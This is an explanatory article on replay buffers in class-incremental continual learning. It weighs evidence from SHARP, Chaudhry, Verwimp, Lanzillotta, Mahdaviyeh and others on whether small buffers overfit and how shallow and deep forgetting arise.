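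### Is overfitting the reason wider windows do worse?

Overfitting would appear as higher accuracy on the stored examples than on unseen examples of the same classes. Gurbuz and colleagues reported only accuracy on test images. Lower test accuracy is consistent with overfitting but could have other causes.

SHARP's results on the letters show no harm from cutting each letter's share of the memory to about half. Widening the window from one episode to two reduced the share from 25 examples to 12.5, and final accuracy rose slightly. Halving the memory without changing the window reduced the share from 25 to 13, and accuracy went from 55.9% to 55.8%. If a small share does cause overfitting here, the damage probably starts below about 12 examples per letter.

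At that point, the wider window has also kept units in F adjustable for longer, as the table shows. With *m* = 4, units from five episodes can change at once, and the only protection for the four older groups is a few examples per letter. Gurbuz and colleagues could have separated the effect of later freezing from that of each letter's smaller share of the buffer by keeping *m* = 1 and cutting the buffer to 12 activations. That would leave six per letter, about as many as with *m* = 4, without delaying the freezing.

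Each past letter also receives less replay as the window grows, because the total amount of replay stays the same. Each past letter makes up half of the replayed material with *m* = 1 and an eighth with *m* = 4. SHARP still reuses each stored activation the same number of times on average, because the buffer still holds 50. Accuracy on a letter could therefore fall because the network trains on it too little, rather than because it overfits the letter's few examples.

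Raising *m* from one to four also changes the classifier. The long-term memory can't hold more entries for a class than the short-term memory has examples, so the limit falls from 25 entries per letter to about six. Having fewer entries to compare with a test image could lower accuracy even if training worked perfectly.

Any overfitting from repetition would affect narrow windows too. On MNIST, SHARP makes 30 passes through about 12,000 new images in each episode. It replays one stored activation for each new image in every pass, drawing from a store of 50, so it uses each activation about 7,200 times per episode. Twenty-five examples per class offer more variety than six, but they are still very few for that much training.

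### Classes that return

In all the tests so far, each class arrived only once. Gurbuz and colleagues also built sequences in which earlier classes could return. For each place in an episode, they chose a new class with probability *η* and otherwise a class the network had already seen.

Accuracy was generally higher when classes returned more often, and SHARP needed fewer new units as it learned. Old classes that keep returning in the new data provide some of the practice that replay would otherwise supply. Dropping them from the buffer probably does less harm then, although the researchers did not compare different windows on these sequences.

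### Later work

SHARP's scores date from 2023 and come from small networks that mostly started from scratch. Even joint training reached only 33.9% on CIFAR-100.

Gurbuz and colleagues tested NICE, their replay-free successor to SHARP, on six image collections. When the replay methods had the smallest memory budget, NICE beat all eight of them on five collections, often narrowly. On the sixth, CIFAR-100, NICE scored 20.3% and x-DER, an extension of DER, scored 24.7%. When the replay methods had four times as much memory, at least one of them beat NICE on every collection.

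SHARP without replay (*m* = 0) works much like NICE, but only SHARP fell behind quickly on the letters. A plausible reason is that NICE can estimate which episode an image came from. This fits the view that SHARP without replay struggles mainly to choose between classes from different episodes.

The researchers compared NICE only with methods that replay images, so they left out SHARP. They suggested adding replay of the latest one or two episodes to NICE as future work. This would be a useful test because NICE already works without replay, so any improvement would be easier to attribute to replaying the recent classes.

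Mouchon (2026), in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, tested recent-only replay on a classifier that had no frozen units to protect earlier learning. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs arrived 20 at a time over 50 episodes. DINOv2, a large pretrained network that stayed fixed, turned each photograph into a list of features, and only a linear classifier on top of it learned. The table shows the final accuracy on the 100 classes from the first five episodes.

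| Replay | Accuracy on the oldest classes |
|---|---|
| None | 65.8% |
| Last five episodes only | 41.2% |
| Three examples of every class | 78.8% |
| Full buffer | 83.7% |

With a different pretrained network, I-JEPA, accuracy on the oldest classes was 25.9% without replay and 0% with replay of the last five episodes. Mouchon concludes that rehearsing only recent material actively displaces older material.

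The likely mechanism is that training on other classes lowers the scores of absent ones. Without replay, only the 20 new classes lower the old scores. Replaying the last five episodes adds as many as 100 more classes that lower them, but no examples that raise them again. SHARP avoids this because it has no class scores.

Mouchon ran each version only once, but the gaps between them are much larger than the few tenths of a point that the paper attributes to variation between runs. A more important limitation is that the results cover only the oldest classes, where recent-only replay should do worst. The experiment also didn't give each policy the same amount of memory, so it can't show which one gives the best overall accuracy for a fixed number of slots.

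Three examples per class did well here partly because the classifier was simple. Mouchon found that a larger classifier retained less, and attributes this to overfitting the small buffer. Replaying so few examples may therefore risk overfitting more in a network like SHARP's, where many layers are still learning.

Another recent method favours older material. *EvoBrain* (2026) trains models on a series of tasks that use electrical recordings of the brain. It gives older tasks a higher chance of replay, on the grounds that they have gone through more later updates and are more vulnerable to forgetting. While the model learns task *i*, an earlier task *t* has the weight

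*w_t* = 1 − exp(−0.8(*i* − *t* + 1)).

The preference for older tasks is mild. The most recent past task has a weight of 0.80, the one before it 0.91, and much older ones nearly 1, so the oldest task is at most about 1.25 times as likely to be replayed as the most recent one.

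## Does repeated training on a few stored examples cause overfitting?

A network that keeps replaying a small buffer usually memorises it, which can lower its accuracy on unseen examples of the old classes. The size of the drop depends on how similar the new data are to the old, how long the network trains and which examples the buffer holds. Even so, in the experiments below, plain replay from a tiny buffer covering every past class did at least as well as no replay, and usually much better.

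Gurbuz and colleagues suspected overfitting when SHARP did worse with wide windows, but they didn't measure it. Chaudhry and colleagues quote a 2017 paper by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, who already thought that training on the buffer together with new data would "obviously" overfit the stored examples. Their method, GEM, uses the buffer only to correct each update, as its successor A-GEM does.

### How often a stored example comes up

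Overfitting is a reasonable worry because stored examples are repeated so often. According to *Rethinking Experience Replay* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020), a network that learns CIFAR-10 in five episodes with 500 memory slots replays an image stored early on about 5,000 times, but sees each new image only 50 times, once per pass through the episode.

If the network replays one stored image for every new one, 50 passes through 50,000 images produce 2.5 million replays, or 5,000 per memory slot. SHARP repeats each activation even more often, 7,200 times in a single MNIST episode.

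### Ten stored digits

Chaudhry and colleagues tested the worry with two episodes of MNIST. Both episodes contained all ten digits, but at different angles. A small network learned the first episode to 85% accuracy and stored one image of each digit. The researchers then continued training in different ways and measured accuracy on unseen digits from the first episode:

- Training on the ten stored images alone cut accuracy from 85% to 40%.
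- Training on the stored images together with new digits at almost the same angle raised accuracy above 85%.
- When the new digits nearly contradicted the old ones (an upside-down 2 can look like a 5), training on both brought accuracy down to 30%, which was worse than training on the stored images alone.

More detailed results for two angles separate memorising from harm:

| New digits | Accuracy on the ten stored digits | Accuracy on unseen digits from the first episode |
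|---|---|---|
| 1,000, turned by 10° | 100% | 86.2% |
| 20,000, turned by 10° | 100% | 91.6% |
| 1,000, turned by 90° | 100% | 69.4% |
| 20,000, turned by 90° | 100% | 33.4% |

The network fitted the stored digits perfectly in all four cases, but its accuracy on unseen digits ranged from 33% to 92%, so perfect accuracy on the buffer does not prove harm. At 90 degrees, accuracy on unseen digits halved when the network trained on twenty times as many new digits with the same buffer. This drop looks more like ordinary forgetting than overfitting to the ten stored images.

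A-GEM, which uses the buffer only to correct updates, never beat direct training on the buffer. It scored 82.5% and 91.5% at 10 degrees, and 52.1% and 33.0% at 90 degrees. Replay also beat training on the new digits alone at every angle the researchers compared, including the one where accuracy fell to 30%.

### New data as a regulariser

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that the new data act as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely. A network trained on only ten images can change in almost any way that doesn't affect its output on those ten. Also training on thousands of new digits at a similar angle rules out most of these changes, because recognising the new digits takes the same features as recognising the stored ones. The effect is stronger with more new data, but it helps only if the episodes are similar.

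The experiment favoured this effect because both episodes contained the same ten digits. A new 2 rotated by 10 degrees is practically another training example of the old 2. In class-incremental learning, a new episode contains no examples of the old classes, although its images may still help preserve general features such as edges and textures.

The effect also fades as the network learns the new data. Zhang, Bifet and colleagues (2022), in *Repeated Augmented Rehearsal*, studied networks that make one pass through the data but take several gradient steps on each new batch, drawing a fresh batch from the buffer for each step. After about five steps, the loss on the new batch was 10 to 100 times lower than the loss on the replayed batch. By then, the new batch had little influence on the weights, and training was close to training on the buffer alone.

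When the network took ten training steps per batch on Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes, its loss for the first episode was 2.1 on stored images and 7.9 on test images. Accuracy on both Mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-100 fell when the network took more than two steps per batch. The buffer stayed the same size, so a shortage of examples can't explain the fall. Repeated training on the stored images could explain it, but the network also repeated each new batch and may have overfitted the new classes as well.

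Zhang and colleagues also worked out how heavily replay weights the stored examples. For reservoir sampling with one step per batch, experience replay in effect minimises

(total loss on the new episode) + *βλ* × (total loss on the buffer as it was when the episode began).

Here *λ* is the number of examples in the new episode divided by the number of slots. The other factor is *β* = 1/(1 + 2*N*_cur/*N*_past), where *N*_cur counts the examples seen so far in the current episode and *N*_past those in all earlier episodes. Each stored example therefore counts *βλ* times as much as each new one. If all episodes are the same size, *β* at the end of an episode rises from 1/3 in the second episode to 9/11 in the tenth, so the risk of overfitting grows with the number of episodes.

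In their experiments with 2,000 slots, *λ* ranged from about 1 to 6. For SHARP on MNIST, with 12,000 new images per episode and 50 slots, it would be 240. The formula doesn't strictly apply to SHARP, which doesn't use reservoir sampling, but the ratio shows how unusually small its buffer was relative to the new data. Replaying fewer classes doesn't lower the ratio, because it depends on the size of the whole buffer rather than on each class's share.

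### One, three, five or thirteen examples per class

Chaudhry and colleagues also varied the number of stored examples on longer sequences of photographs. On CIFAR-100, the network learned 17 episodes of five classes each. It made a single pass through the data, and the researchers told it at test time which episode each image came from, so it only had to choose among five classes. These are the results with a ring buffer:

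| Examples per class | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 40.6% | 34.7% | 55.7% |
| 1 | 56.2% | 49.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 60.9% | 53.5% | 71.4% |
| 5 | 62.6% | 54.2% | 73.6% |
| 13 (10 for birds) | 64.3% | 55.9% | 75.5% |

On CIFAR-100, storing one example of each class raised accuracy by 15.6 points, and storing twelve more raised it by only another 8.1. A single image per class was evidently quite useful, even though the network replayed it several hundred times on average. The gain from more examples doesn't measure how much the network overfitted, because extra examples would both make memorisation less harmful and provide more information about the class.

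When a network gets no episode labels at test time, storing one example per class can do almost nothing to prevent forgetting. In *TEAL*, Shaul-Ariel and Weinshall (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100 in ten episodes, with 100 passes through each. Plain replay scored 10.3% with 100 slots (one per class), 18.2% with 500 and 36.5% with 2,000. *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (Bonicelli, Boschini and colleagues, 2022) reports 9.3% on the same division of classes with no protection against forgetting.

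Buffer size can't fully explain that failure, because ER-ACE scored 24.4% and X-DER 28.0% with the same 100 slots. ER-ACE differs from plain replay mainly by using separate losses for new and stored images, so that learning new classes interferes less with old ones in the classifier. A network with one stored example per class can therefore fail for reasons that have little to do with memorising that example.

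### The edge of the low-loss region

*Rehearsal revealed* (Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars, 2021) gives a geometric account of why replay works despite memorisation and why memorisation still does damage. Each possible setting of the network's weights can be pictured as a place on a map, where the height of the ground is the loss on a given set of data. A low-loss region is a connected area where the loss stays below some small value, so all the networks in it perform about equally well on that data.

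At the end of the first episode, the weights are in a low-loss region for that episode's data. The loss on the stored examples is almost zero, so their gradients are tiny, while the new examples have large ones. The first steps of the second episode therefore move the weights towards a good solution for the new classes. Near the edge of this region, the loss on the stored examples rises steeply, and their gradient grows until it balances that of the new data. The weights then move along the edge and settle there.

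The edge of the low-loss region is in a slightly different place for the buffer than for the full data. At some settings of the weights, the network classifies all the stored images correctly but gets many other images of the same classes wrong. These errors don't affect training, which uses only the loss on the stored images, so the weights end up where the loss is low on the buffer but has already risen on the full data.

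Verwimp and colleagues tested this account on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the first 25 classes of Mini-ImageNet, without episode labels at test time. They stored 50 images per episode for MNIST and 100 for the others. One test followed the straight line between the weights after the first episode, *w*₁, and those after the second, *w*₂. Points on this line are

(1 − *α*)*w*₁ + *αw*₂, with *α* between 0 and 1.

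A hump in the loss along this line would suggest that the two networks were in separate low-loss regions. Over 100 runs on Mini-ImageNet, the average loss on the first episode's test images rose steadily along the line, with no hump. It also rose steadily along the line from *w*₁ to the weights after the fifth episode. There was no hump between networks trained with different random buffers either, so the choice of stored images had not led to different regions.

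Along the same lines in weight space, the loss on stored images stayed close to zero. The loss on the first episode's full training data was also low near *w*₁ but much higher at the other end. The loss on test images became steeper after the second episode and steeper again after the fifth. This fits the idea that the network stays connected to its old solution but drifts further up the side of the region with each episode.

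If the weights are too close to the edge, a few training steps on the buffer alone should move them back inwards. Verwimp and colleagues tried this by adding up to 20 such steps at the end of each episode. They trained the networks for ten passes through each episode to encourage overfitting.

| Total slots | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72.9% → 82.3% | 46.7% → 47.4% | 25.7% → 29.8% |
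| 500 | 87.1% → 90.0% | 65.1% → 66.2% | 39.7% → 42.3% |
| 1,000 | 90.2% → 91.8% | 70.7% → 70.8% | 46.6% → 47.4% |

The gains on MNIST and Mini-ImageNet were largest with the smallest buffer, as the account predicts. On CIFAR-10, the gains were small at every buffer size and mostly within the variation between runs.

Training on the buffer alone was very damaging for the rotated digits but helped here, where the smallest MNIST buffer held about ten images per digit instead of one and 20 steps left little time to overfit. The extra steps may also have corrected a bias towards the newest classes, because the buffer contained equal numbers of images from every episode. That could explain the gains even if the steps did not move the weights away from an edge.

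Later theory also supports replaying old examples after the new ones. *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2025) compares this order with mixing old and new examples, using a linear model simple enough to give exact formulas for forgetting and error. Replaying afterwards works better when the episodes are dissimilar, and its advantage grows as they become more dissimilar. This agrees with the results on rotated digits, where mixing in new data helped only if the new digits resembled the old.

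Verwimp and colleagues therefore disagree with Chaudhry and colleagues about whether new data generally protect against overfitting, but both groups consider replay worthwhile. In Verwimp and colleagues' experiments, replay raised average accuracy over no replay by 60 points on MNIST, 9 on CIFAR-10 and 7 on Mini-ImageNet.

### Altering the stored images

If repeating identical images causes harm, varying them should help. Buzzega and colleagues noticed that some replay software randomly altered each image once, before storing it, and replayed that same version every time. They stored the original instead and applied a new random alteration at each replay. With a memory of 200 images, this raised accuracy from 24.1% to 44.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.7% to 13.9% on CIFAR-100.

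Without any protection, the CIFAR-10 network scored 19.6%. Plain replay therefore added less than five points, and altering the images added another twenty points without using more slots. This is strong evidence that the network had been making poor use of its buffer.

Zhang and colleagues combined random alterations of the images with ten gradient steps per new batch. This raised accuracy by 9 to 17 points over plain replay on four image collections. With 2,000 memory slots, for example, accuracy rose from 19.0% to 27.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 24.0% to 39.3% on CORe50, a collection of everyday objects. Taking 20 steps per batch caused no clear drop in accuracy, whereas without the alterations, taking more than two steps lowered it on two of the collections.

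Altering the images without extra steps lowered accuracy on three of the four collections, and extra steps without alterations also lowered it on three. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to two opposite problems. A network that passes through a large stream once may learn too little from it while overfitting its few stored examples. Extra steps help with the first problem but worsen the second, and altered images do the reverse.

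Varying the stored images can help a larger buffer more than a smaller one. Zhang and colleagues' method helped more with 5,000 slots than with 2,000 on three of the four datasets. When Buzzega and colleagues added altered images to HAL, another replay method, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 6 points with 200 slots and by 20 with 1,000. If the only benefit were to make up for having few examples per class, the smaller buffers should have gained more. Varying the images evidently has other benefits too, so the size of the gain is a poor measure of the harm from overfitting.

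### Smoothing the network's responses

Another remedy limits how sharply the network's output can change when its input changes slightly. A function *f* has a Lipschitz constant *L* if

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)‖ ≤ *L*‖*x* − *y*‖

for every pair of inputs. With a small *L*, two similar images must produce similar outputs. A network that has merely memorised an image can have a large *L*, because it may classify that image correctly and a slightly different one wrongly.

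Each layer of weights has a constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs. Multiplying these constants gives an upper limit for the whole network. For instance, three layers that each have a constant of 2 can together stretch a difference by a factor of at most 8. Bonicelli and colleagues estimate each layer's constant from the replayed examples and add a penalty that holds the constant near a learned target while also pushing it towards zero.

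They first looked for signs of memorisation. After each of five episodes on CIFAR-10, they slightly altered images from the first episode and recorded which alterations left the prediction correct. The range of these alterations narrowed for images stored in the buffer, but gradually disappeared for images that weren't stored.

They also tried to identify which images from the first episode were in the buffer, using only the trained network's confidence when classifying slightly altered versions of each image. This was easier with smaller buffers, and harder when the network had trained with the smoothness penalty. The network's confidence can therefore partly reveal which images were stored.

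The penalty improved accuracy modestly. Across the methods tested, the average gain was 2.3 percentage points on CIFAR-100, 2.1 on Mini-ImageNet and 4.4 on photographs of birds. On CIFAR-100, ER-ACE rose from 36.5% to 38.4% with a 500-slot buffer and from 48.4% to 50.3% with 2,000 slots, so the smaller buffer did not benefit more.

Some of this improvement for ER-ACE seems to come from smoother responses in general, rather than from treating the buffer specially. When Bonicelli and colleagues smoothed responses around new images instead of stored ones, ER-ACE reached 37.5% with 500 slots and 50.4% with 2,000. The same change made DER++, a version of DER, perform worse than it did without any penalty, so smoothing around stored images is the more reliable choice.

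### Choosing examples worth memorising

If a network is going to memorise one to three images of each class, it matters which ones. Shaul-Ariel and Weinshall's method, TEAL, looks for typical images. It places all the images of a class in the network's feature space, where similar images are close together, and computes

typicality(*x*) = 1 / (average distance from *x* to its 20 nearest neighbours).

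Images in crowded areas score higher than unusual ones. Choosing only by this score could produce several near-duplicates, so TEAL first divides the class into clusters, then takes the most typical image from each of the largest clusters that have no chosen image yet. When new classes arrive and each class's share of the memory shrinks, TEAL drops the images it chose last.

On CIFAR-100 with 100 slots, TEAL raised the accuracy of ER-ACE from 24.4% to 31.1% and of X-DER from 28.0% to 31.1%. With 2,000 slots, the gains were smaller, at 2.7 and 1.1 points. TEAL changes only which images fill the slots, so the gains come from storing better ones. Some of the harm that seems to come from memorising a small buffer therefore comes from memorising unrepresentative images.

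TEAL, which chooses the images to store, did not improve plain replay with 100 memory slots. Accuracy stayed at about 10%, because plain replay was failing for a reason other than the choice of images.

Yanowsky and Weinshall (2026), in *Leveraging Complementary Embeddings for Replay Selection in Continual Learning with Small Buffers*, point out that an image that looks representative now can turn out to be a poor choice for replay later. A classifier's features emphasise the differences between the current classes and compress everything else, including differences that may matter once new classes arrive. Their method therefore also uses features that a second network learns without class labels. They too report the largest gains with small buffers.

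### Small buffers in 2025 and 2026

Recent results confirm that storing a single example per class can be quite effective when the network knows which episode an image comes from. *CARES* (Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues, 2026) gave networks 100 memory slots for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, which they learned in 20 episodes with a single pass through the data. Selecting the stored images uniformly led to 59.0% accuracy, while other selection methods ranged from 52.6% to 61.6%. Careful selection added less than three points in this test, but it added ten when some classes had many more training images than others.

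*Uniform Herding* (2026) separates the number of examples in the store from the number the network retrieves for replay. On CIFAR-100 in ten episodes, changing the size of the store affected the results more than changing the number retrieved. If heavy repetition were the main problem, the number retrieved should have mattered more than it did. The result suggests that, within the ranges tested, having few examples matters more than replaying them often.

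The generalisation gap is a direct measure of overfitting. It is the difference between a model's loss on its training data and on unseen data. According to *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025), this gap shrinks as the total number of new and stored examples grows, and a small buffer can generalise about as well as a larger one. This fits Chaudhry and colleagues' view that new data can limit overfitting to old examples. The paper also stresses choosing representative examples, as TEAL does.

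Replaying outliers is especially risky when examples are scarce. *CD^2* (2026) studies networks that learn each new class from only a few training images. Accuracy rose gradually as the network replayed more old images, but replaying unusual ones made it harder for the network to generalise and to retain old classes.

The number of stored examples needed depends on the standard, because a buffer can prevent a great deal of forgetting and still fall well short of the best methods. In *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition*, Erden (2026) built a system that refines its knowledge of each class without overwriting what it already knows. On MNIST, an ordinary network with a buffer of 80 images retained old digits about as well as this system, although the digits returned repeatedly in the main version of the test. *Memory-efficient Continual Learning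 with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* (2026) estimates that methods that select real examples usually need up to 100 per class to stay competitive.

### Harmful compared with what?

It is well established that networks memorise small buffers. There is also good evidence that this memorisation lowers accuracy, but the size of the loss varies widely. Altering the stored images raised accuracy by 20 points in one CIFAR-10 experiment, while smoothing the network's responses typically raised it by two to four.

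Even if a network overfits a tiny buffer, the evidence suggests that it does no worse than it would without replay. With 200 slots, plain replay in Buzzega and colleagues' experiments scored 72.5% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 20.1% for no replay. On CORe50 the scores were 19.5% and 8.9%. On CIFAR-100, where there were two slots per class, replay was ahead by only about one point.

Mouchon found that replaying only recent classes harmed performance on the oldest ones. Overfitting to stored examples of the oldest classes can't explain this, because the buffer held none.

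SHARP's argument requires both that two examples per letter generalise poorly and that the extra slots for recent letters help more than the imperfect protection two examples would have given each old letter. None of these studies of overfitting tested the second claim.

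## What happens to a class that is replayed a little, and to one that is not replayed at all?

If all of a network's weights can change, it soon responds to a class that gets no replay much as it would to a class it never learned. Replaying a few examples usually keeps the class distinguishable inside the network, but the final layer may still misclassify it because so few examples don't cover the full range of the class. Frozen units, as in SHARP, keep what they learned about a class even without replay.

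### Two kinds of forgetting

In a typical classifier, the earlier layers compute features, and the final layer uses them to score each class. *Asymptotic Analysis of Shallow and Deep Forgetting in Replay with Neural Collapse* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In deep forgetting, the features no longer separate the old classes. In shallow forgetting, they still do, but the network misclassifies examples from those classes.

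Shallow forgetting is the drop in the network's accuracy on an episode's classes between just after it learns them and after a later episode. Deep forgetting is the same drop measured with a new linear classifier trained on the network's frozen features. If the network's accuracy on 0s and 1s falls from 98% to 40% while the new classifier's falls only from 99% to 95%, shallow forgetting is 58 points and deep forgetting is 4, so nearly all the damage is in the final layer.

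The new classifier trains on the full data for the old classes, including images that are no longer in the buffer. Low deep forgetting shows the features still contain the information, but a network in use would not have the data to recover it this way.

Lanzillotta and colleagues trained a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, from scratch on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They also further trained two pretrained networks. One was a ResNet, trained on CUB200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. The other was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, trained on CIFAR-100. Each network learned its classes in ten episodes. In each run, the buffer kept a fixed percentage of every past episode's images, and this percentage ranged from 0% to 100% across runs. Each training batch gave every episode equal weight.

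Small buffers preserved most of the separation between old classes, but preserving the network's own accuracy took much larger ones. The gap between the two closed only when the buffer held nearly all the old data. DER, FDR and iCaRL showed the same gap on CIFAR-100.

The researchers report exact figures for one variant, in which a ResNet learned CIFAR-100 in four episodes with its features limited to ten numbers. The buffer held 5% of the old images, or 25 per class.

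| What the network had to do | Shallow forgetting | Deep forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among all classes | 52.3 points | 26.2 points |
| Use the same labels for new kinds of image | 46.4 points | 35.1 points |
| Choose within a known episode | 18.5 points | 14.9 points |

When the network had to choose among all classes, shallow forgetting was twice as large as deep forgetting, but 26 points of deep forgetting is still a lot. A small buffer does not always preserve the features well, at least when 100 classes have to share ten numbers. And 25 images per class is far more than the two per letter in SHARP's comparison.

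### How features gather around class averages

The explanation that Lanzillotta and colleagues offer depends on neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. It appears when training continues after the network already classifies every training example correctly:

- The features of all training examples in a class move towards the class average, until there is almost no variation within the class.
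- The class averages end up the same distance from their common centre and as far apart as possible.
- The weights of the final layer line up with these averages.
- The network in effect chooses the class with the nearest average.

With *K* classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages, measured from the centre, is −1/(*K* − 1). The angle is 120° for three classes, which form a triangle, and about 96° for ten.

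The *K* averages span a subspace of the feature space with only *K* − 1 dimensions, which the researchers call the active subspace. With two classes, it is a single line. Because the final layer's weights line up with the averages, only changes within this subspace affect the scores. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't require the network to preserve anything in the other directions.

*CÆNL* (2026) cautions that an important proof of neural collapse treats the features as free variables, which leaves out how a real network learns them. Lanzillotta and colleagues observed collapse in their own networks in every episode. Their theory describes the end of long training, but they acknowledge that forgetting probably begins in the early steps of an episode.

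### When a class has no replay

The researchers propose that a class without replay behaves like a class the network has never seen. They tested this on CIFAR-100 by measuring how much of each class average lay in the active subspace. Soon after a new episode began, this share fell almost to zero for the old classes, about the same as for classes that had yet to arrive. The network's average output for an old class then favours none of the current classes. For example, a network now training on 2s and 3s would, on average, divide its probability evenly between them when given a 0.

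Anything that still separates the old classes lies outside the active subspace. There it is exposed to weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If *μ_c*(*t*₀) is the average of old class *c* when collapse sets in at step *t*₀, its value at a later step *t* is

*μ_c*(*t*) = (1 − *ηλ*)^(*t* − *t*₀) *μ_c*(*t*₀),

where *η* is the learning rate and *λ* the strength of weight decay. This covers only the part outside the active subspace, since the other part has already gone.

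In the CIFAR-100 experiments, *η* was 0.1 and *λ* was 0.0001, so the average shrank by one part in 100,000 at each step. An episode had 5,000 new images, which the network went through 200 times in batches of 64, or about 15,600 steps. An average of length 10 would shrink to about 8.6 in one episode, and would take about 69,000 steps to shrink to 5. With weight decay ten times as strong, it would shrink to 2.1 in one episode.

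At the usual settings, this decay is too slow to explain the sudden drop at the start of an episode. The formula also assumes that the active subspace stays fixed, which is true only until the next episode brings new classes.

Shrinking all the averages equally would do no harm if the variation within each class shrank at the same rate. What matters is the distance between two classes relative to their spread, which the researchers measure with a signal-to-noise ratio:

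SNR = ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₂‖² / (variance of class 1 + variance of class 2).

Old examples still vary within the active subspace, even though their average there is zero, and weight decay does not steadily remove this variation. Suppose the squared distance between two old classes is 100 and their total variance is 50, half of it inside the active subspace. The ratio of squared distance to variance is 2. Once all lengths outside the subspace have halved, the squared distance is 25 and the variance is 31.25 (25 inside the subspace and 6.25 outside), so the ratio falls to 0.8.

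Weight decay also helps protect old classes, because it limits the growth of the current classes' averages, which would otherwise increase the variation inside the active subspace. If there is neither weight decay nor such growth, old classes can stay partly separable indefinitely. A class that isn't replayed is therefore unprotected, but it won't necessarily be lost completely.

### When a class has a little replay

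Replaying a class brings it back into the loss, so part of its average stays in the active subspace. Lanzillotta and colleagues model the features of a replayed class as a mixture in which a share *π* behaves as if the network were training on all the data for that class, and the rest behaves as if there were no replay. The share is 0 when the buffer is empty and 1 when it holds all the data.

In this model, the signal-to-noise ratio of two old classes eventually settles at a level proportional to

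*r*² = (*π* / (1 − *π*))².

This is above zero for any *π* above zero, so any replay at all keeps the classes separable in the limit. The guarantee can be very weak, though. When *π* is 0.5, *r*² is 1, but when *π* is 0.1, *r*² is only about 0.012. The result also assumes that even a tiny buffer makes *π* positive, which the researchers did not prove for real networks.

The guarantee also requires balanced batches. If old classes are too rare in training, their features can crowd together near the origin, an effect called minority collapse. On long sequences, replaying only as many old examples as new ones doesn't keep the batches balanced. So besides keeping two examples of every letter in the buffer, the network would have to replay the old letters more often.

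### Why the final layer draws the boundary in the wrong place

Neural collapse is stronger with small buffers. The features of a class's stored examples gather tightly around one point, while those of unseen images of the same class remain spread out. If a buffer contained one 0 and one 1, their features would be two points, and countless boundaries would separate them perfectly. Training on these two examples cannot determine which of those boundaries also separates the unseen digits.

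Lanzillotta and colleagues identify two ways a small buffer misrepresents a class. The stored examples lack some of the class's variation, because five examples can vary in at most four directions, however many features the network has. The average of each class's stored examples also lies too far from the common centre.

To separate the effects, they built simple linear classifiers for Tiny-ImageNet from each class's average and the typical variation within classes. Accuracy dropped sharply when they ignored the true variation, and dropped further when they also replaced the true averages with averages from the buffer. A classifier that took both from the buffer did worse than the network's final layer.

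They suggest that correcting these distortions could make small buffers work much better, but they have not shown this. They tried to stop the averages from growing as new classes arrived by giving the new classes' final-layer weights the same typical size as those of the old classes. This stopped the growth but hardly changed accuracy.

With one stored image per class, ER-ACE did much better than plain replay. Shallow forgetting could also explain this, since ER-ACE mainly changes how new classes affect old ones in the final layer.

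### Pretrained networks and separate outputs

Deep forgetting was negligible in the pretrained networks, even with very little replay. This is probably because pretraining on a large and varied collection produces features that already separate many kinds of object, so these features change less when the network learns new classes.

The final layer can forget a class even when the network's features are good. In Mouchon's experiment with ImageNet, the pretrained network was fixed, so deep forgetting was impossible and all the harm from recent-only replay was shallow forgetting.

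Giving each episode its own set of outputs, called a head, reduces shallow forgetting. Each image must then be labelled with its episode, and the network chooses only among that episode's classes. Errors on new classes don't alter the old heads, and the scores of old and new classes are never compared. Separate heads also prevent minority collapse, even without replay. The boundary can still be inaccurate, but it separates fewer classes.

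That partly explains why one stored example per class helped so much in Chaudhry and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, where the network was given the episode, but helped plain replay so little when the network had to choose among all 100 classes.

### Can a few examples be worse than none?

A tiny buffer can be worse than no replay, although the experiments on overfitting suggested otherwise. In *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting*, Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025) found cases where replaying one old example protects it but makes the network forget more of the old examples that it does not replay.

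A small linear model shows how. Its output is a weighted sum of three inputs, and it has already learned the correct outputs for *x*₁ = (1, 0, 0) and *x*₂ = (1, 1, 1). It now has to raise its output for *x*₃ = (0, 1, 0) by 1. Gradient descent makes the smallest change that works:

- Without replay, it adds 1 to the second weight. The output for *x*₁ stays correct, and the output for *x*₂ is off by 1.
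- With *x*₂ replayed, it adds 1 to the second weight and subtracts ½ from each of the others. The output for *x*₂ stays correct, and the output for *x*₁ is off by ½.

The total squared error falls from 1 to ¼, so replay helps if the two examples matter equally. But if *x*₁ occurred in ten earlier episodes and *x*₂ in only one, the total over all episodes rises from 1 to 2.5.

Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also proved that, for some pairs of episodes, replaying randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average. In their linear setting, replay cannot do harm if there would be no forgetting without it, and it does no harm on average when the two episodes are sufficiently different.

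They then tested small networks on handwritten digits, averaging over 80 runs. When a network learned 0 and 1 and then 6 and 7, replay always reduced forgetting. When it learned 0 and 6 and then 1 and 7, replaying two examples increased forgetting, and replay helped only with four or more examples. The researchers suspect that 0 and 6 look so similar that the boundary between them depends heavily on which examples the buffer holds. Accuracy fell by less than ten points even without replay, so forgetting was much milder than in the split-digit tests in which a network had to choose among all ten digits.

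The choice of example also mattered for rotated digits. When the digits in the second episode were rotated by 45 degrees, replaying a single 4 reduced forgetting by about three points, while replaying a single 5 made almost no difference.

### When more rehearsal stops helping

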